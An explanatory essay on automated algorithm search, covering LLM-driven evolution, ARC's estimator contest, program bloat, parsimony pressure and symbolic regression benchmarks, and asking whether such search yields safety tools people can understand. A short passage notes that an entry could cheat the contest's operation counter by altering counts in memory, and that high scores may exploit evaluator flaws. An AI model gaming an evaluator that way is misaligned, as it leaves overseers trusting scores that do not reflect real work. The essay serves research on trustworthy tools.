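# Can automated algorithm search produce safety tools that humans can understand?

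## Automated algorithm search and four senses of understanding a tool

In automated algorithm search, a computer proposes programs, runs them, and bases the next round of proposals on the ones that do best. A piece of code called the *evaluator* gives each program a number, its *score*. In genetic programming, the older form of search, the software randomly mutates and recombines programs. In the newer form, LLM-driven evolution, a large language model writes the changes, as in Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Researchers have applied these searches to mathematical constructions, scheduling rules and code for graphics processors, and some now use them to look for tools meant to make AI systems safer.

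Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate how often a neural network will fail by producing a dangerous output. It has an agent (a language model that can write and run code) search for an estimator, and the agent returns a program of several hundred lines. On every network where the laboratory can measure the failure rate directly, the program is more accurate than any known method. Nobody at the laboratory can explain why it works, and they must decide whether to rely on it for a network whose failures are too rare to measure.

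Something like that hypothetical case has already happened, with less at stake. Mark (2026), in *Reflection on CMIMC Programming*, describes how his team won a student programming contest. For one of the games, the team spent hours working out strategies at a whiteboard, then had an AI system cross-breed them overnight. The resulting programs ran to hundreds of lines and scored highest in the team's own tests. Mark tried to follow what they were doing, gave up, and submitted several of the best. He was uncomfortable finishing first with code that nobody on the team understood.

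Anyone can check a faster sorting routine by seeing whether its output is in order. But a safety tool may be used in cases where nobody can check its answers, and trusting it there requires more than its past score.

### The search loop

*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) describes the procedure in a few symbols. A person supplies a starting program *p*₀ and an evaluator with a function *F*, which assigns a real number to any program that can run. For a fixed number of rounds, *T*, the system picks a parent program *p* from its database, has a model write a child *p*′, computes *F*(*p*′), and adds the child to the database. The goal is to find the program with the highest *F*. A program's length, its clarity and the reason it works matter only to the extent that *F* rewards them.

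The evaluator is the main way the person's purpose gets into the search, so it has to be designed carefully. With a language model in the loop, the person can also write instructions, but selection still follows the score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search for better training methods and used a separate program to score the results. That program loads the trained model, runs the tests, and returns a score and a pass-or-fail verdict on whether the model has lost general ability. The agents never see the test questions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit behind a 2026 contest for estimators of network behaviour, acknowledged that an entry could cheat the tool that counts its arithmetic operations, for example by altering the counts in memory. A high score can therefore come from a good algorithm or from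 a flaw in the evaluator, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

At the start, a person can usually read both pieces of code, the starting program and the evaluator. Then the system begins choosing parent programs. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule as a random choice weighted towards high scorers. Many systems also divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately, which keeps the programs diverse. An observer sees a growing family tree of programs with a score on every node.

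Next the language model reads a parent, or two parents whose ideas it should combine, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The patch often includes a short description of what the edits are for. Genetic programming can't provide this because random mutations have no purpose to describe. However, the description only gives the intended effect of the edits, and the code may do something else. The evaluator then runs the child and returns its score, sometimes with timings and error logs. The loop repeats until it runs out of time or rounds, or reaches a target score.

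Liang and colleagues interviewed eight software engineers and graduate students, all fluent readers of code, as they explored a finished run of 50 programs in the interface of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system for LLM-driven evolution. The participants could not tell from the code and scores what idea each program implemented. "There is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand," one said. Two found the patch descriptions the most helpful thing on the screen, once they had located them. A co-author of the paper, who was an experienced user of the system, worked around the problem by pasting the code into ChatGPT and asking for the idea.

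The group then built an interface that puts the ideas first and lets the user intervene. In a seven-day demonstration, the same co-author noticed that the best program so far used at most 20 of its allowed 50 seconds. He told the system to keep searching until just before the limit, which raised the score from about 44,000 to 44,500, and merging in a complementary program brought it to 45,000. He understood a program in the middle of a search well enough to improve it, but there was no parallel run without him, so the automatic search might have found the same gains. In a separate study, 12 participants rated how well they could understand a run, averaging 6.2 out of 7 with the new interface and 4.65 with ShinkaEvolve's. The feature they valued most was a chat assistant that explained the code. These ratings were self-reported, and nobody measured whether participants could predict what the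 programs would do.

At the end of a run, the person has the best program, its score and, if the system kept it, a record of every program, prompt, score and parent-child link, which *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls a search trace. Most reports give only the best score. Pelleriti and colleagues point out that the same score can come from new algorithmic structure, better settings for an old strategy, a recombination of ideas the language model already had, or overfitting to the evaluator. The trace can help tell these apart, but it is a lot to read. Their collection of 121 runs, each only 100 rounds long, contains 10,672 distinct programs.

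### Three kinds of safety tool

The tool in the opening example is an estimator of network behaviour. Let *b* equal 1 when a network's output is dangerous and 0 when it is not. The failure rate is then the average of *b* over the inputs the network might receive. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the network on many random inputs and count the failures, but this works badly for rare events. If the rate is one in a million, a hundred thousand random inputs will turn up no failures about nine times in ten. ARC also worries that a highly intelligent system may not fall for a staged temptation, so even a huge number of tests could miss the situations that matter. A *mechanistic estimator* works from the network's weights instead of sampled inputs. The goal of ARC's contest is to estimate the average output of small networks with random weights. This is far more modest than estimating a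 failure rate, and ARC regards even that as an unfinished first step.

A search can also aim at interpretability methods, which help someone see how a model arrives at its outputs. In *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a single file that defines a model for predicting a number from a table of data. The agent tries to make the model both accurate and easy to interpret from its printed description. These are simple statistical models, but one task in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) deals with the internals of language models. In that task, coding agents try to improve sparse autoencoders, which re-express a language model's internal activity as a small number of active "features", in the hope that people can understand each one. The agents are told to improve the trade-off between faithful reconstruction and sparsity on held-out data (data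 the search never saw), and the improvement has to carry across two families of language model. The instructions do not require the features to become easier for people to interpret.

Chen and colleagues' agents search for training methods that reduce misbehaviour. Each agent proposes a method, trains a small language model with it for about half an hour, and receives a score for how far the model has moved away from a fault such as deception or sycophancy. Understanding this kind of tool means understanding both the method and the model it produces. A person may follow every line of the training program and still not know what it changed inside the network. Each agent does have to document its method before training, in a short paper giving the objective, the data and the motivation. The system freezes the text before any results come in, so that nobody can revise it to fit them.

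### Readable, simulatable, explained, verified

"Understanding" a tool can mean at least four things. A program is *readable* if a competent person can follow what each part does. It is *simulatable* if a reader can use its description to predict its output on a new input. It is *explained* if someone can say why it works and where it should stop working. It is *verified* if a test or proof has established that it has some stated property, whether or not anyone can explain it.

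The first two senses closely resemble concepts in the literature on interpretable models. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes simulatability, the transparency of the whole model, from decomposability, the transparency of its individual components. Simulatability is demanding because, according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a human must be able to inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output. There is no standard way to measure this. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), Virgolin and colleagues gave people formulas with multiple-choice questions about the output and counted correct answers.

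Singh and colleagues turned the same idea into a test that a search can run thousands of times, by using a language model as the reader. In their example, the data come from the rule *y* = 3*x*₀ + 2*x*₁ plus noise, and a simple linear model fits them as 2.98*x*₀ + 1.97*x*₁ + 0.03*x*₂ + 0.01. The language model sees only that printed summary and must predict the fitted model's output when *x*₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The correct answer is 5.97. The language model passed this kind of question but failed when asked to find an input that gives a target output, even though the formula contains everything needed. So whether a tool counts as simulatable depends on the question and the reader, and a pass by a language model does not show that a person would pass.

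A small program from ARC's contest shows how far the four senses can come apart. pscamillo (2026), in *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation*, worked on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, where each neuron passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The inputs to the network are random draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the task is to estimate the average output of every neuron in the last layer. The standard method carries the neurons' means and covariances forward from layer to layer. It treats the signals entering each layer's neurons as Gaussian, which is exactly right only at the first layer. On that assumption, a neuron whose input has mean *m* and standard deviation *s* has an average output of *m*Φ(*m*/*s*) + *s*φ(*m*/*s*), where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the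 standard normal. In outline, with the Gaussian formulas tucked into one function:

```
mean, cov = zeros(256), identity(256)
for W in weights:
    mean, cov = mean @ W, W.T @ cov @ W
    mean, cov = relu_moments(mean, cov)
return 0.9921 * mean
```

Everything in the program except the constant 0.9921 is textbook material. The program is readable, because anyone who has taken a course in probability can follow each line. It is not simulatable by a person, because the answer depends on about two million weights. It is verified in a limited sense, because pscamillo repeatedly fitted the constant on 80 networks and applied it to 20 others, changing which networks were held out each time, and the squared error on the held-out networks fell by a factor of between 2.7 and 3.6.

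pscamillo partly explained the value 0.9921. The best correction is 1.000 at the first layer and falls gradually to about 0.992, so the error builds up as the calculation moves through the network. Measurements ruled out lopsided distributions as the cause, since the lopsidedness averages close to zero. The distributions do have heavier-than-Gaussian tails, but a standard first-order correction for them does not produce the number. Nobody has derived it, and *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey of the contest's public write-ups, lists the derivation as an open problem. The survey also reports that several contestants made a sign error when trying to correct for non-Gaussian shape, and suggests rechecking some of pscamillo's negative results.

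The missing explanation starts to matter as soon as someone wants to use the program on a different network. pscamillo found that the bias grows with depth and shrinks with width, and that it was the same under two common ways of setting the initial weights. That is useful, but it comes from measurement. Someone with a 64-layer network would have to fit the constant again, which means having reliable answers to fit it to. (The program is also no champion: its error score is nearly four times that of the contest's plain sampling reference. And it came out of a person's investigation with AI assistants, not out of an unattended search.)

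ARC distinguishes a good score from a gain in understanding, and has a separate prize for the second. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC says it is less interested in methods that rely on fine-tuned constants or on opaque code optimised by language models. It also asks contestants who are unsure why their code works to label their explanation as guesswork, and to say if it came from a language model and nobody validated it. This rule is sensible outside the contest too, because a language model will readily give a plausible reason for the value 0.9921, and plausibility alone doesn't make that reason an explanation in the sense used here.

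A long machine-checked proof can establish a property even if nobody will ever read the whole proof, because a proof checker goes through the steps mechanically. *A technique census of Phase 1* describes a smaller, related case from the contest. Kellen Heraty's entry runs each network on 66,048 carefully chosen directions. Heraty proved, with computer-checked arithmetic, that for an idealised version of these networks no other fixed set of that many points with non-negative weights could lower a standard measure of error by more than about 0.023 per cent. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the choice of points, not the submitted program's neuron pruning or arithmetic shortcuts. Heraty acknowledges in the write-up that the guarantee "does not explain the leaderboard score".

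## Why evolved programs grow longer than they need to be

pscamillo's estimator is only a few lines long because a person wrote it and had no reason to add more. Programs that come out of an automated search are often much longer, and much of the extra length may do nothing. Researchers in genetic programming began to notice this in the early 1990s. The average program in a run would stay about the same size for a number of generations, then start growing quickly while the scores barely moved. They named the problem *bloat*: growth in program size without a matching gain in score. Growth alone isn't bloat, since a run usually starts from small random programs, which often have to get longer before they can solve the problem at all.

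Bloated programs are slow to run, can do worse on new cases, and are hard for people to read. Genetic programming is a good place to study the problem because it uses no language model whose coding style could affect program length, so the growth must come from the search loop itself.

### Trees and inactive code

In the standard form of genetic programming, which John Koza set out in a 1992 book, every program is a tree. The leaves are variables and constants, and each internal node is an operation that combines the branches below it. A program's size is its number of nodes. The first population is a set of random trees. A program's score is called its *fitness*. To pick a parent, the system often holds a tournament, in which it draws a few programs at random and takes the fittest. It then makes a child by *crossover*, replacing a random branch of one parent with a copy of a random branch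 from another, or by *mutation*, replacing a random branch with new random code.

Here is a small tree of the kind that such a system might produce:

```
          +
        /   \
      *       *
     / \     / \
    x   x   -   +
           / \ / \
          y  y x  3
```

It computes *x*² + (*y* − *y*)(*x* + 3). Since *y* − *y* is always zero, the right-hand branch adds nothing, and the 11-node program gives the same answers as the three-node program *x* × *x*. The right-hand branch is *inactive code*, meaning code that never runs or whose result doesn't affect the output. It is easy to spot here, but in a tree of several hundred nodes, the zero might come from a long expression that nobody recognises as zero, and a reader would have to study the whole branch to learn that it could be ignored.

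### Four explanations of bloat

One early explanation is that inactive code protects the rest of the program. Most random crossovers damage a program that works. Suppose crossover is equally likely to cut at each of the 11 nodes above. A cut at any of the three nodes of *x* + 3 is safe, because the program will multiply whatever number the replacement produces by zero. So 27 per cent of crossovers are certain to leave the output unchanged. If *x* + 3 grew into a useless branch of 30 nodes, the tree would have 38 nodes and the safe share would be 79 per cent. The larger tree is no better at the task, but more of its children keep its score. McPhee and Miller argued more generally in 1995 that a program's success depends on having children that behave as it does, and that evolution therefore moves towards forms that survive copying.

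Soule and Foster's 1998 *removal bias* theory attributes growth to the position of inactive code, which tends to sit in small branches low in the tree. In the example, the three safe cuts remove branches of 3, 1 and 1 nodes, about 1.7 on average. If the other parent is an identical tree, a random branch from it has 3 nodes on average. The children that are certain to keep their parent's score are therefore about 1.3 nodes larger than the parent on average, even though crossover as a whole adds as much code as it removes. Selection then discards many of the children that crossover damaged, and the slightly larger ones remain.

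*Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) gives another argument, which doesn't depend on protection. Once a search has found a fairly good program, improvements become rare, and most surviving children perform only as well as their parents. For almost any behaviour, there are far more long programs that produce it than short ones. The total number of programs grows rapidly with length; three operations and three kinds of leaf, for instance, can form 27 different trees with three nodes and 7,440,174 with 11. For several classes of program, mathematicians have proved that the fraction with any given behaviour levels off as length increases, so the number with that behaviour keeps rising along with the total. A search that picks without bias among equally good programs will therefore mostly pick long ones.

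Langdon and Poli tested the role of selection on a standard problem, in which a program steers an artificial ant along a broken trail of food. They compared runs that selected parents by fitness with runs that ignored fitness, and concluded that selection by fitness caused the programs' tendency to grow. This is good evidence that bloat requires selection, but weaker evidence for the counting argument in particular, because protection and removal bias also work through selection and lead to the same prediction.

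Later work helps a little to separate these explanations. In *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) tested the protection theory directly, found it incomplete, and attributed most of the growth to the huge number of long programs. But protection probably plays some part. On the ant problem, a length-neutral mutation operator produced no bloat in a hill-climbing search that improved one program at a time, but it did in a population, where programs compete and those with more reliable copies have an advantage.

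The *crossover bias* theory came about a decade later, and it blames short programs. Crossover between trees leaves the average size unchanged, but it changes the spread of sizes around that average. Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, worked out where the spread ends up if every program has the same fitness and crossover is the only thing acting on the population. When every operation takes two inputs, the probability that a tree has *n* internal nodes approaches

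Pr(*n*) = (1 − 2*p*) · C(2*n* + 1, *n*) · (1 − *p*)^(*n*+1) · *p*^*n*

where C(2*n* + 1, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n* + 1, and *p* is a constant that depends on the starting average. For an average of 15 nodes, *p* is about 0.358. The formula then puts 18 per cent of the population at a single leaf and another 12.5 per cent at three nodes. So nearly a third of the programs are tiny, and a long tail of big ones keeps the average at 15. Dignum and Poli, in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, compared the formula with 20 runs of 100,000 programs each. After 500 generations the average size was 14.49 and the distribution fitted closely.

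A one-leaf program can't solve any problem of interest, so selection based on fitness rarely picks it as a parent. The parents are then larger than average, and so are their children. Crossover keeps producing tiny programs and selection keeps rejecting them, so the average size rises a little each time.

Dignum and Poli also tested this mechanism by giving every program the same fitness but barring a program from becoming a parent if it had already appeared more than a set number of times. Short programs reappear most often because there are so few of them. The average size rose substantially, even when a program could appear 200 times before the bar applied. Rejecting short programs is therefore enough to cause growth, even without inactive code or differences in fitness. It is harder to say whether this is the main cause in an ordinary run. Poli, McPhee and Vanneschi (2008), in *The impact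 of population size on code growth in GP*, acknowledged that the theory implicitly assumes a population large enough to contain all the relevant sizes, and that it leaves open what it means for short programs to be "unfit". The theory also can't explain bloat in searches that use only mutation.

None of the four theories is generally accepted, and they are compatible with one another. The counting argument applies most broadly because it covers any unbiased search among programs of varying length. However, a language model's edits are biased, so the argument alone is not enough to predict whether LLM-driven evolution will produce bloated programs.

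### The arithmetic of growth

Whatever the cause, bloat has to show up in which programs the system selects. Take a population of *N* programs with sizes *ℓ*ᵢ and fitnesses *f*ᵢ, and write *μ* for the mean size and *f̄* for the mean fitness. Under fitness-proportional selection, a program with twice the fitness is twice as likely to become a parent, so program *i* has probability *f*ᵢ/(*N f̄*). The expected size of a parent is the mean of *ℓ* × *f* divided by *f̄*. The covariance of size and fitness, Cov(*ℓ*, *f*), is the mean of *ℓ* × *f* minus *μ f̄*, which makes the expected size of a parent *μ* + Cov(*ℓ*, *f*)/*f̄*. If crossover and mutation are neutral about size, as crossover between trees is on average, the children have the same expected size as their parents. Therefore

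expected change in mean size = Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) / *f̄*

In *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, Poli and McPhee (2008) connected program growth to George Price's 1970 theorem about inherited traits in biology, treating program size as the trait.

Suppose there are four programs, with sizes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 nodes and fitnesses of 4, 5, 5 and 6. The mean size is 25 and the mean fitness is 5. The sizes differ from their mean by −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the fitnesses from theirs by −1, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying these pairs and averaging gives a covariance of (15 + 0 + 0 + 15)/4 = 7.5. The mean size should therefore grow by 7.5/5 = 1.5 nodes in the next generation. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since the programs are selected with probabilities 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, which makes the average parent 26.5 nodes.

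The equation holds regardless of why longer programs have higher fitness. The 40-node program may contain a useful idea that needs 40 nodes, or the short programs may be broken. In both cases the covariance is positive and programs get longer on average, so the covariance alone doesn't establish whether that growth is bloat.

*Parsimony pressure* is any rule that favors shorter programs during the search. The oldest kind subtracts a penalty for size, so selection uses *f* − *cℓ* instead of *f*, where *f* is the program's fitness, *ℓ* is its length in nodes, and *c* is the penalty per node. People usually had to find *c* by trial and error, and a value that works for one problem may not work for another. If *c* is too small, the programs bloat anyway. If it is too large, the penalty outweighs fitness almost entirely, and the search settles on tiny programs that do nothing useful.

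Poli and McPhee showed how to calculate *c* instead. The covariance of size with the penalised fitness is Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) − *c* Var(*ℓ*), where Var(*ℓ*) is the variance of the sizes. Setting this to zero gives

*c* = Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) / Var(*ℓ*)

In the example, the variance is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225)/4 = 125, so *c* = 7.5/125 = 0.06. The penalised fitnesses are 3.4, 3.8, 3.2 and 3.6, and the expected size of a parent is exactly 25. *c* is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size. Because this slope changes as the population changes, the system has to recalculate *c* in every generation.

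Of the four programs, the 40-node program has the highest fitness, but the penalty makes the 20-node program the most likely parent. If the 40-node program was best because it contained a real advance, the penalty has made that advance more likely to disappear.

The same algebra gives the penalty for any target, not only for zero growth. If *d* is the desired change in mean size, then

*c* = (Cov(*ℓ*, *f*) − *d f̄*) / (Var(*ℓ*) − *d μ*)

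To let the example population grow by one node, *c* should be 0.025. To shrink it by five nodes, *c* has to be 0.13, which makes the fittest program the least likely parent of the four, with an 11 per cent chance. Poli and McPhee reported tight control of average size in their experiments, including runs in which they let programs grow for a while and then made them shrink. On one standard problem, average size over 500 generations followed targets that stayed at 150 nodes, rose by one node per generation, or traced a sine wave. A person can therefore set the average size of evolved programs, but the equation doesn't help them decide what that size should be.

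### Other ways to keep programs short

The simplest remedy is a hard limit on a tree's depth or its number of nodes. The limit might be set 50 to 200 per cent above the estimated size of the smallest solution, but that size can be hard to estimate for a new problem. A depth limit also fills the population with bushy trees in which most branches reach the maximum depth, while a size limit tends to produce long, stringy trees. Many systems have made things worse by adding an unchanged copy of the parent to the population whenever a child exceeds the limit. Programs closest to the limit have the most such children, so the system copies them most often. Giving the oversized child a fitness of zero, or discarding it and trying again, avoids this.

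Dignum and Poli unexpectedly found that a length limit can also speed up early growth. In their experiments on a parity task (deciding whether a string of four bits has an even number of ones), a tighter limit made the most common program size rise faster during roughly the first 10 to 15 generations. They attribute this to crossover bias: a limit leads to more very short programs, selection rejects them, and program sizes move towards the limit faster. The limit still caps size eventually. They advise applying it only once the average size passes some threshold. Another option is a depth limit that starts low and rises only when a deeper tree beats every program found so far.

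*Lexicographic* parsimony pressure uses size only to break ties between equally fit programs, in favor of the smaller one. Nobody has to choose a penalty per node, and a fitter program never loses because of its length. But the rule has little effect when ties are rare. Suppose the system picks parents from the four example programs by tournaments of two, with replacement. Without parsimony pressure, the average parent has 30.6 nodes, a growth of 5.6 nodes in one generation. (The covariance formula above doesn't apply here, because tournaments depend only on which program is fitter, not by how much.) With lexicographic pressure, the growth is still 5.0 nodes, because only the 20-node and 30-node programs tie with each other. When the score is a continuous error, programs that behave differently rarely tie exactly.

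In a double tournament, programs compete twice, once on fitness and once on size. For example, the system might hold two ordinary fitness tournaments and then pick the smaller of the two winners 70 per cent of the time. In the four-program example, this cuts the growth to about 3.5 nodes. The person running the search still has to choose the probability, but unlike a penalty per node, it keeps the same meaning if someone rescales the scores.

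The *Tarpeian* method, which Poli introduced in 2003, picks some of the longer-than-average programs at random and gives them a fitness of zero. Giving zero fitness to about 26 per cent of the longer programs would hold the average at 25 nodes in a large population with the same mix of programs as the example, under the fitness-proportional selection used earlier. The system doesn't need to run these programs, which saves time when evaluation is slow, but it may discard an excellent program without evaluating it.

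Multi-objective selection treats fitness and size as separate goals. It favours a program unless another is better on one goal and at least as good on the other. This rules out the 30-node program among the four examples, because the 20-node program is just as fit. The other three remain, and a person can decide afterwards whether one more point of fitness is worth another 20 nodes. People who search for scientific formulas face the same choice between accuracy and length.

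Luke and Panait (2006) tested combinations of these methods in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*. They added each of nine methods to an ordinary depth limit and tried each combination on four genetic programming problems. Limiting depth and penalising size together was generally more effective than doing either alone. They looked for settings that suited each problem and for settings that worked across all four. The general settings are more useful for a new search, which has no earlier runs to tune against.

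### How much bloat slows a search

Experiments like these can't establish how a search will behave on larger problems. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) proves bounds on the running time of a much simpler system, which keeps only one tree. In each round, the system copies the tree, makes one or more random edits, and replaces the original with the copy unless the copy scores worse. Each edit inserts, deletes or relabels a leaf. With bloat control, the system also rejects a copy that has the same score but is larger, which is lexicographic parsimony pressure again.

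One of their two test problems, MAJORITY, has *n* variables, and each leaf of the tree is either a variable or its negation. A variable counts if it appears at least once and at least as often as its negation. The score is the number of variables that count. Three copies of *x*₁ score no more than one, so the extra two are redundant. They also give some protection, because the tree can pick up as many as three negated copies of *x*₁ without losing the point. In the other problem, ORDER, only the first leaf for each variable matters, so any later leaves for that variable are inactive.

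Let *T* be the number of leaves in the starting tree. With bloat control, the expected number of rounds to reach a perfect score grows in proportion to *T* + *n* log *n* on both problems. Without it, the number of rounds on MAJORITY grows at least as fast as *T* + *n* log *n* and no faster than *T* log *T* + *n*(log *n*)³, so uncontrolled bloat slows the search on this problem by at most logarithmic factors. For ORDER without bloat control, the best bound that Doerr and colleagues list is proportional to *n* times the largest size the tree reaches during the run, which gives no guarantee without a separate limit on that size.

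The MAJORITY result is mildly reassuring about computing time but less so about readability, since a search can reach a perfect score quickly and still return a tree full of redundant leaves. The problems are also artificial. Their internal nodes only join branches, and the search uses no population or crossover.

The number of edits per round, a detail of the proofs, probably does matter for practical systems. If the system makes only one edit per round, bloat control keeps out any new redundant leaf, but if it can make several, a redundant leaf can enter alongside an edit that improves the score, because the system ignores size when the new copy is fitter. A language model's patch usually contains many edits, so useless code could enter an LLM-evolved program in the same way, even under a rule that always prefers the shorter of two programs with equal scores.

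### Short programs can still be obscure

Parsimony pressure favors shorter programs, with length usually counted in nodes or lines. Shortening a program often helps a reader, especially when it removes a branch like (*y* − *y*)(*x* + 3). But a short program can still be hard to understand. The constant 0.9921 in pscamillo's estimator is a single node, and a length penalty would not help anyone derive it. A short program can also overfit the cases it was scored on. A sine and an addition each add one to a node count, though one may be much harder for a person to follow than the other.

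The following expression, which tests whether a whole number *n* is a power of two, has only seven nodes:

```
(n & (n - 1)) == 0
```

The symbol `&` compares two numbers in binary and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. Subtracting 1 from *n* turns its last 1 into a 0 and any zeros after it into 1s. A power of two has a single 1 in binary, so *n* and *n* − 1 have no 1 in the same position, and *n* `&` (*n* − 1) is zero. Programmers learn this trick from each other, and few would work it out quickly from the code. A loop that keeps halving *n* until it reaches an odd number, and then checks whether that number is 1, is much easier to explain, but it is longer, so a search under parsimony pressure would select the seven-node version.

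The short version also wrongly accepts zero, which is not a power of two. Adding the condition `n > 0` fixes this but makes the program four nodes longer. If the evaluator never tests zero, both programs get the same score. The search then can't distinguish the extra condition from inactive code, and every method described above that penalises length will tend to remove it. A safety tool could lose its check for a rare and dangerous situation in the same way, if the evaluator's tests never include that situation.

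## What symbolic regression shows about short formulas

In *symbolic regression*, a program searches for a formula that fits a table of data. Ordinary regression fixes the form of the formula in advance, such as a straight line, and fits only the constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form, usually by genetic programming. Its main attraction is that a person can read the answer. Makke and Chawla (2022) wrote in their review, *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, that "learnable models are interpretable if expressed as mathematical equations." The seven-node test for powers of two is one reason to doubt this. Symbolic regression is a good place to look for more evidence because researchers already know the right formula for many of the test problems.

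### Choosing from a front of formulas

A longer formula can nearly always fit the data a little better, if only by fitting the noise. Most systems therefore return several formulas of different lengths. The *Pareto front* is the set of the most accurate formulas at each length, excluding any that a shorter formula matches or beats in accuracy.

Suppose someone measures the stopping distance *d* of a car, in metres, at speeds *v* between 5 and 35 metres per second, and a search returns this front (the numbers are invented):

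| Nodes | Formula for *d* | Typical error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.9 | 28.9 |
| 3 | 2.41*v* | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.090*v* · *v* | 3.9 |
| 7 | *v*(0.70 + 0.065*v*) | 1.20 |
| 14 | *v*(0.70 + 0.065*v*) + 0.4 sin(1.3*v*) | 1.17 |

The search also found 3.3*v* − 21.1, which has five nodes and a typical error of 4.5 metres. It is not on the front, because 0.090*v* · *v* is the same size and more accurate.

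One way to choose a formula is to find the step where each extra node reduces the error by the largest proportion. Going from five nodes to seven reduces the logarithm of the error by 0.59 per node, the most of any step. Going from seven to 14 reduces it by only 0.004 per node, which suggests that the sine is fitting noise. A user who knows some mechanics has another reason to pick the seven-node formula, since 0.70 looks like a driver's reaction time in seconds and 0.065 is the value expected for brakes that slow the car by 7.7 metres per second every second. Someone who wants a rule of thumb might still prefer the five-node formula.

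### How PySR searches

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes the open-source system PySR in detail. With the paper's settings, PySR starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas, each with three nodes, such as 3.2 + *x*₁. It picks parents by tournaments of 12 and makes nearly all children by small mutations, such as swapping an operator or adjusting a constant. About one step in a hundred uses crossover. Each new formula replaces the oldest member of the population instead of the worst, which makes it harder for an early success to take over. PySR sometimes rejects a child that fits worse than its parent, and does so more strictly as each cycle goes on.

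After 300,000 of these steps, PySR simplifies every formula with the rules of algebra and tunes the constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It doesn't simplify after every step because inactive code sometimes mutates into something useful. For example, *x* · *x* − *x* · *x* is always zero, but one more mutation can turn it into *x* · *x* − *x* · *y*.

PySR saves the most accurate formula it has found at each size, copies some of these back into the populations, mixes in formulas from other populations, and begins the next cycle. At the end, the user gets the saved list.

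PySR controls the length of formulas with an unusual kind of parsimony pressure. It multiplies a formula's error by a factor that grows with how common formulas of that size have recently been. If a population fills up with 20-node formulas, those formulas become less likely to win tournaments, and the search shifts to both shorter and longer ones. The user can also change how size is measured. Cranmer points out that a dilogarithm may look ordinary to a particle physicist and very strange to someone who studies fluids, so a fixed weight per node won't suit both.

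### Fitting the data without finding the law

The field's standard comparison is Cava Lab's *SRBench*. For the 2021 edition, La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues ran 14 symbolic regression methods ten times each on 252 datasets. More than 100 of these came from equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, so the group could check whether a method had found the equation. The others had no known formula, so the group compared methods on accuracy and the size of the resulting formula. *SRBench++* (de França, Virgolin and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods based on genetic programming tended to do best on these datasets. However, about half of them were variations on one artificial family, which biased the results.

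*Call for Action* (Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) reported a new edition with 25 methods, each run 30 times on each of 24 datasets. It measured accuracy by *R*², the share of the variation in the data that a formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. On the 12 datasets without a known formula, no method was best on all of them, and some that did badly overall were best on a particular dataset. Most of the leading methods tuned their constants numerically, as PySR does.

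The other 12 datasets came from science, and most had a well-known law behind them. Only one method recovered one of the laws, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of a pulsating star and its period. Many other formulas fitted almost perfectly. For Kepler's third law, which says that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun, Imai Aldeia and colleagues list this formula, with an *R*² of 1.00:

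period = 1.98 tanh(0.66 × distance − 0.56) + 0.78

The group standardised all the data first, so both quantities are in standard deviations from their averages. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the formula can never predict a period more than 2.76 standard deviations above average. If the averages are over the six planets in the dataset, that ceiling is less than 40 years, but Uranus takes 84 years to go round the Sun. The held-out test could hardly have caught this, since holding out a quarter of six planets leaves at most two to test on.

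In Cranmer's own tests, the same law was easy to find. He tried six systems on nine laws that scientists had first discovered by fitting data. PySR found seven of the nine, including Kepler's, in all five runs on each law, and never found the other two. In total it succeeded in 35 of 45 runs, compared with 22 for the runner-up. Cranmer wrote PySR, and he acknowledges he was more likely to run it stably than other people's software.

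The two tests also differed in ways that probably mattered more. Cranmer gave each system all the data and eight processor cores, then looked through every formula on the front for the true law. Imai Aldeia and colleagues allowed one core, held back a quarter of the data, and listed the formula closest to the law in size and accuracy, whatever its form. Standardising also made the law longer. With distance in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun and time in years, Kepler's law is *a*^1.5, which has three nodes. In standardised units it becomes *α*(*z* + *β*)^1.5 − *γ*, with nine nodes and three constants that describe this particular set of planets.

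*SymbolicArena* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 methods three hours on each of 50 problems with known formulas. iMCTS, a tree-search method, fitted the data best. FePySR, which adds a neural network to PySR, came closest to the true formulas, scoring 48 out of 100 against 45 for PySR and 42 for iMCTS. A formula that isn't equivalent to the true one can still earn up to half marks, so even FePySR must have found the exact formula in fewer than half of its runs.

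Exact recovery can also be too strict a test. In one run, PySR returned sin(*x*₁) + sin(*x*₂²) with an extra 0.0000000117 on the end, which for most purposes is the correct formula. Claude Opus 5, which Zhang and colleagues used as the judge, marked it as not equivalent to the true formula, and the result scored 49.

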